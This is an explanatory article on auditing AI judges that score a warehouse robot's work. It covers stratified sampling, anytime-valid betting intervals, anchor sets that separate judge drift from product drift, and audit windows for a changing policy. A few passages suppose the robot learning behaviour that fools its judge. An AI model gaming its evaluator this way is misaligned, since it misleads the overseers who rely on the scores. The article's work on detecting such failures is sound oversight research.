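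This is why the company can't estimate the robot's failure rate from low-pass auditing, which leaves many groups with no chance of an audit. Giving every group a small random chance of an audit would fix this, but if φ is 1%, a single false pass among 1,000 fetches lowers the estimate by 10 percentage points. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps every audit probability above a fixed minimum.

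### Why one measurement of the judge is not enough

Correcting the judge's later scores with error rates measured only once can give wrong estimates if the kinds of failure change. Suppose that when the rates are measured, most failures are dropped boxes, and the judge passes 97% of good fetches and 10% of bad ones. Later, most failures are boxes with crushed undersides, and the judge passes 70% of bad fetches. If the robot now succeeds 80% of the time, the judge passes 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 70% = 91.6% of fetches. Correcting this with the old error rates gives an estimated success rate of (0.916 − 0.10) / (0.97 − 0.10), or about 94%, instead of 80%.

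Ameur and colleagues tested this shortcut on four partly simulated agents whose episodes differed in ways that affected the judge's accuracy. Correcting every agent's score with the same error rates biased the estimates by up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 repetitions. Random audits with the reweighted formula kept the bias below 0.3 points. Ameur and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of web agents, which they did not rerun. It found that three AI judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest third of attempts but only 18% to 48% among the longest.

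Measuring a judge's error rates can also take more human labels than auditing the agent directly. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight language models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, which gave 56 pairs. Even under ideal assumptions, only six pairs needed fewer human labels than direct auditing for the same precision, and none did on a second set of questions with images.

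A judge can agree with people most of the time and still fail this test. Suppose 80% of fetches are good, and the judge passes 95% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. It is right 88% of the time, but by Choi and colleagues' formula, measuring its error rates takes 53% more labels than direct auditing. The same judge is useful if the company audits the robot's own fetches at random. With the reweighted formula, the company then needs about 26% fewer audits than with a plain random sample, because the audits measure the robot's success directly and the judge only reduces the noise. Grouping fetches by the judge's verdict before sampling takes about 36% fewer audits than the plain sample.

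### Where to spend the audits

Dividing episodes into groups (strata) before drawing a random sample from each is called stratified sampling. Apart from a small adjustment for the share of each group audited, the estimate's variance is the sum over groups of

(group's share of all episodes)² × (variance of verdicts in the group) / (audits in the group)

The best plan, Neyman allocation, gives each group audits in proportion to its share of all episodes multiplied by the standard deviation of its verdicts. In the example with 900 passes, 90% of passes and 10% of fails are successes, so both groups have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the best plan divides the audits in proportion to their size, with 135 for passes and 15 for fails. Its standard error is 2.4 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for the 100 and 50 audits above and 3.1 for 150 fetches drawn without groups.

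Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 exam questions, for which the model also stated its confidence. They grouped the answers into confidence bands and simulated audits with the answer key, so the results were free of human error. With 200 audits, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points when every band got the same number of audits, 2.46 with proportional allocation and 2.41 with the ideal allocation. The large drop from 4.56 is mostly because equal allocation works badly when one band contains most of the answers. Two hundred answers drawn without any bands would have an error of about 2.8 points, so proportional allocation needs about a fifth fewer audits for the same error. The model's stated confidence was not an accurate probability, but it only had to separate answers with different success rates.

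Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured how much each further refinement adds. They used three sets of human preferences between chatbot answers, and human verdicts on whether the evidence cited by 19 question-answering systems supported the systems' answers. Every item also had an automatic score. They hid the human judgments and revealed only those that each method requested, up to a quarter of the total.

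Grouping items into ten bands by score gave the most dependable gain. Without the bands, the squared error was 7% to 62% higher on the preference data and more than twice as high for most of the 19 systems. Using the scores again to correct the estimate added little. Even the best possible linear correction, which requires knowing all the human verdicts, reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5.3%. This makes sense because items in the same band already have almost the same score.

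Giving more audits to the bands with uncertain scores was riskier. Across the 19 systems, the effect on squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, almost all scores in the top band were close to 1, so the rule cut that band's audits from 25 to five, but people approved only 77% of its answers. A warehouse judge that gives near-certain scores to every box with an intact top would cause the same problem.

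The company could instead use some audits for a pilot to learn which bands vary most, but this can bias the estimate. Suppose 10% of fetches in a band are failures and the pilot audits five of them. If it finds no failures, the company stops auditing the band. Otherwise it audits 20 more and averages all 25. The pilot finds no failures 59% of the time, which leaves the estimate at zero. The average estimate is 5.3%, about half the true rate, because the company audits further only when the pilot overestimates the failure rate, so estimates of zero are never corrected.

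In Liu and colleagues' tests, allocations learned from a pilot did worse than allocations based on the scores alone for all 19 systems. Averaging the two allocations did better than using the scores alone for 17 of the systems, but in only one of eight tests on preference data. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

Ao and colleagues report a more favourable result for adaptive auditing. In synthetic tests, concentrating audits where the judge was least reliable cut total costs by 48% to 50% compared with auditing uniformly. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that such savings depend on which method adaptive auditing is compared with. One adaptive method beat a uniform-auditing version of itself for 18 of the 19 systems, but beat proportional sampling within score bands for only four.

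A method that estimates each agent's performance more accurately can also be worse at identifying the best agent. When Liu and colleagues allocated 100 audits per system according to the scores' uncertainty, they chose the wrong system as best 14.2% of the time, compared with 10.1% under proportional allocation. A company choosing between saved versions of its robot should therefore test how often a method picks the best version.

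Liu and colleagues recommend starting with five to ten score bands, proportional random samples and a weighted average. Fewer bands are better when the budget is small. If a band gets only two audits and both are successes, its estimated variance is zero and the interval is too narrow.

### Stopping when the result looks good

An ordinary 95% interval is valid for one look at a sample whose size doesn't depend on the results. If the company recalculates the interval after every audit and stops when it likes the result, each recalculation is another chance for the interval to miss the true rate. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 streams of up to 3,000 episodes and monitored them continuously. Ordinary intervals contained the true rate at every look in only 53.5% of the streams.

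Anytime-valid intervals allow any number of looks. The idea is to bet against a claim and reject it if the bets win too much money. Suppose the company audits random fetches one by one to test the claim that at least 5% of them fail. It starts with an imaginary $1. Each success multiplies the money by 1.05, and each failure multiplies it by 0.05. If exactly 5% of fetches fail, the average multiplier is

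0.95 × 1.05 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 1

The game is then fair, and a higher failure rate makes it a losing one. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 in such a game is at most 1 in 20. The company can therefore check its balance after every audit and reject the claim with 95% confidence once it has $20.

That takes 62 successes in a row, only three more than a test with a fixed sample size needs. But one failure loses 95% of the money. With smaller bets, which multiply the money by 1.025 or 0.525, a failure loses just under half, but the company needs 122 successful fetches in a row. To get an interval, the company plays a separate game for each possible success rate and keeps the rates it hasn't rejected. It can use the reweighted values from the general formula instead of raw verdicts, which allows the audit probabilities to vary and depend on earlier results.

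Intervals of this kind contained the true rate at every look in 99.5% of Ameur and colleagues' streams. They were wider on average than ordinary intervals, so being able to stop early makes the estimate somewhat less precise.

Choosing audits well can recover part of that loss. Gao and colleagues audit most often where the human verdict is hardest to predict from the judges' scores. The verdict has a standard deviation of 0.5 for an episode with a 50% chance of approval and 0.1 for one with a 99% chance, so they audit the first episode five times as often unless the minimum applies. On votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' answers, the method needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method.

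The result can still be valid when audits come back late. Ao and colleagues adapt anytime-valid intervals to delayed verdicts and prove that the delay postpones a decision by at most the longest wait for an audit.

### Whether the judge or the robot has changed

Suppose the judge's pass rate falls from 90% to 82% in a week. The robot may have got worse, or the supplier may have updated the judge's model. The company can tell which by having the judge rescore anchors, a fixed set of recorded fetches that people have already judged. The robot's training can't affect the old recordings, so if the judge starts scoring them differently, the judge has changed.

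*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) builds an alarm on this principle. One monitor tracks the judge's scores for new items, and another tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels on the anchors. If the anchor alarm goes off first, or within a set number of items after the other alarm, the method attributes the change to the judge. Otherwise it attributes the change to the system being scored. Both monitors use the betting method, so continuous checking doesn't inflate the false-alarm rate. An ordinary test repeated on a rolling window raised an alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed.

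Li tested the method on 1,498 chatbot answers with human ratings, in streams of 1,200 items. Partway through each stream, a newer, slightly more lenient model replaced the judge. With 200 anchors and one rescored after every five items, the method detected the change in all 60 runs, after about 500 items. With 50 anchors and one rescored after every 20 items, it detected the change in only four runs. On a second dataset, made up of summaries, the method detected the change in 50 of 60 runs with the larger anchor set.

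A stricter judge is more dangerous because its lower scores look like a failing product. Li created one by changing the judge's instructions. The method correctly attributed the lower scores to the judge in 110 of 120 runs when it waited up to 300 items for the anchor alarm, and in 91 when it waited only 50. With too few anchors, the main alarm usually went off long before the anchor alarm. In a test with a simulated harsh judge, the method with the smaller anchor set wrongly attributed the lower scores to the product in 48 of 60 runs.

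Anchors can't detect every loss of accuracy, though. If the robot starts crushing the undersides of boxes, an unchanged judge will score the anchors as before while passing many more bad fetches. The company needs fresh random audits to discover this.

| Judge's scores on anchors | Judge's agreement with fresh audits | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Any change in the pass rate comes from the robot or its tasks |
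| Changed | Changed | The judge has changed |
| Unchanged | Lower | The robot's new behaviour fools the judge, or the evaluators' standards have changed |

Having evaluators judge some anchors again would help separate the two explanations in the last row. Li also recommends refreshing the anchors periodically, because people's idea of good work can change.

Netflix uses fresh human ratings for this purpose. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes AI judges that check Netflix's short explanations of why it recommends a title. During tests, people rated about 300 new explanations a week. The company compared these ratings with the judges' verdicts and added the ratings to a benchmark that began with about 900 examples. If agreement falls too far, the system revises the judges' instructions, subject to human review.

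The system assessed hundreds of thousands of explanations a week, so even if 300 random ratings found no failures, thousands of explanations could still be bad. Kong and colleagues also treat a lasting fall in the first-attempt pass rate as a sign that the model writing the explanations has got worse. Li's experiments show that a stricter judge can cause the same fall, so the company would need to check the judge before drawing that conclusion.

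### When old audits describe an older policy

A robot's policy keeps changing during training, so last week's audits may not reflect its current performance. Ameur and colleagues' anytime-valid guarantee covers only an agent that stays fixed. The company can discard old audits, but then it has fewer to estimate from.

Suppose evaluators audit 2% of fetches at random, the success rate is around 80%, and it changes by one percentage point every 250 fetches. An average over the last *w* fetches estimates the success rate from about *w*/2 fetches ago, so it lags behind the current rate. The last column combines the sampling error and the error from this lag as the square root of the sum of their squares.

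| Window | Audits in it | Sampling error | Error from lag | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 fetches | 10 | 12.6 points | 1 point | 12.7 points |
| 1,000 fetches | 20 | 8.9 points | 2 points | 9.2 points |
| 2,000 fetches | 40 | 6.3 points | 4 points | 7.5 points |
| 4,000 fetches | 80 | 4.5 points | 8 points | 9.2 points |

If *v* is the variance of a single verdict, *a* the share of fetches audited and *d* the change in the success rate per fetch, the best window is

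w = (2v / (a × d²))^(1/3)

With *v* at 0.16, *a* at 0.02 and *d* at 0.00004, the best window is about 2,150 fetches. If the robot changes eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long. The company won't know *d* exactly, but the table shows that a window half or twice the best length increases the error by only about a fifth. An ordinary confidence interval leaves out the lag, so a long window can produce a narrow interval around an outdated figure.

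The company can get a better estimate by averaging the judge's scores over the last 500 fetches and correcting that average with audits from the last 4,000 fetches. For the judge that is right 88% of the time, the combined sampling error is about 4 points, and the judge's scores lag by only about one point. This works as long as the judge's error rate is steady. If the robot has just discovered a behaviour that fools the judge, the older audits will hide the problem, so the company should compare the correction from the newest audits with the correction from audits across all 4,000 fetches.

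To make a claim about the robot it will put to work, the company can freeze the policy and audit 300 random fetches from that version. At 50 fetches an hour, the robot needs six hours to make them, and the audits use half of the 600 judgements. If training resumes afterwards, the bound still applies to the saved version but not to the robot that training produces next.
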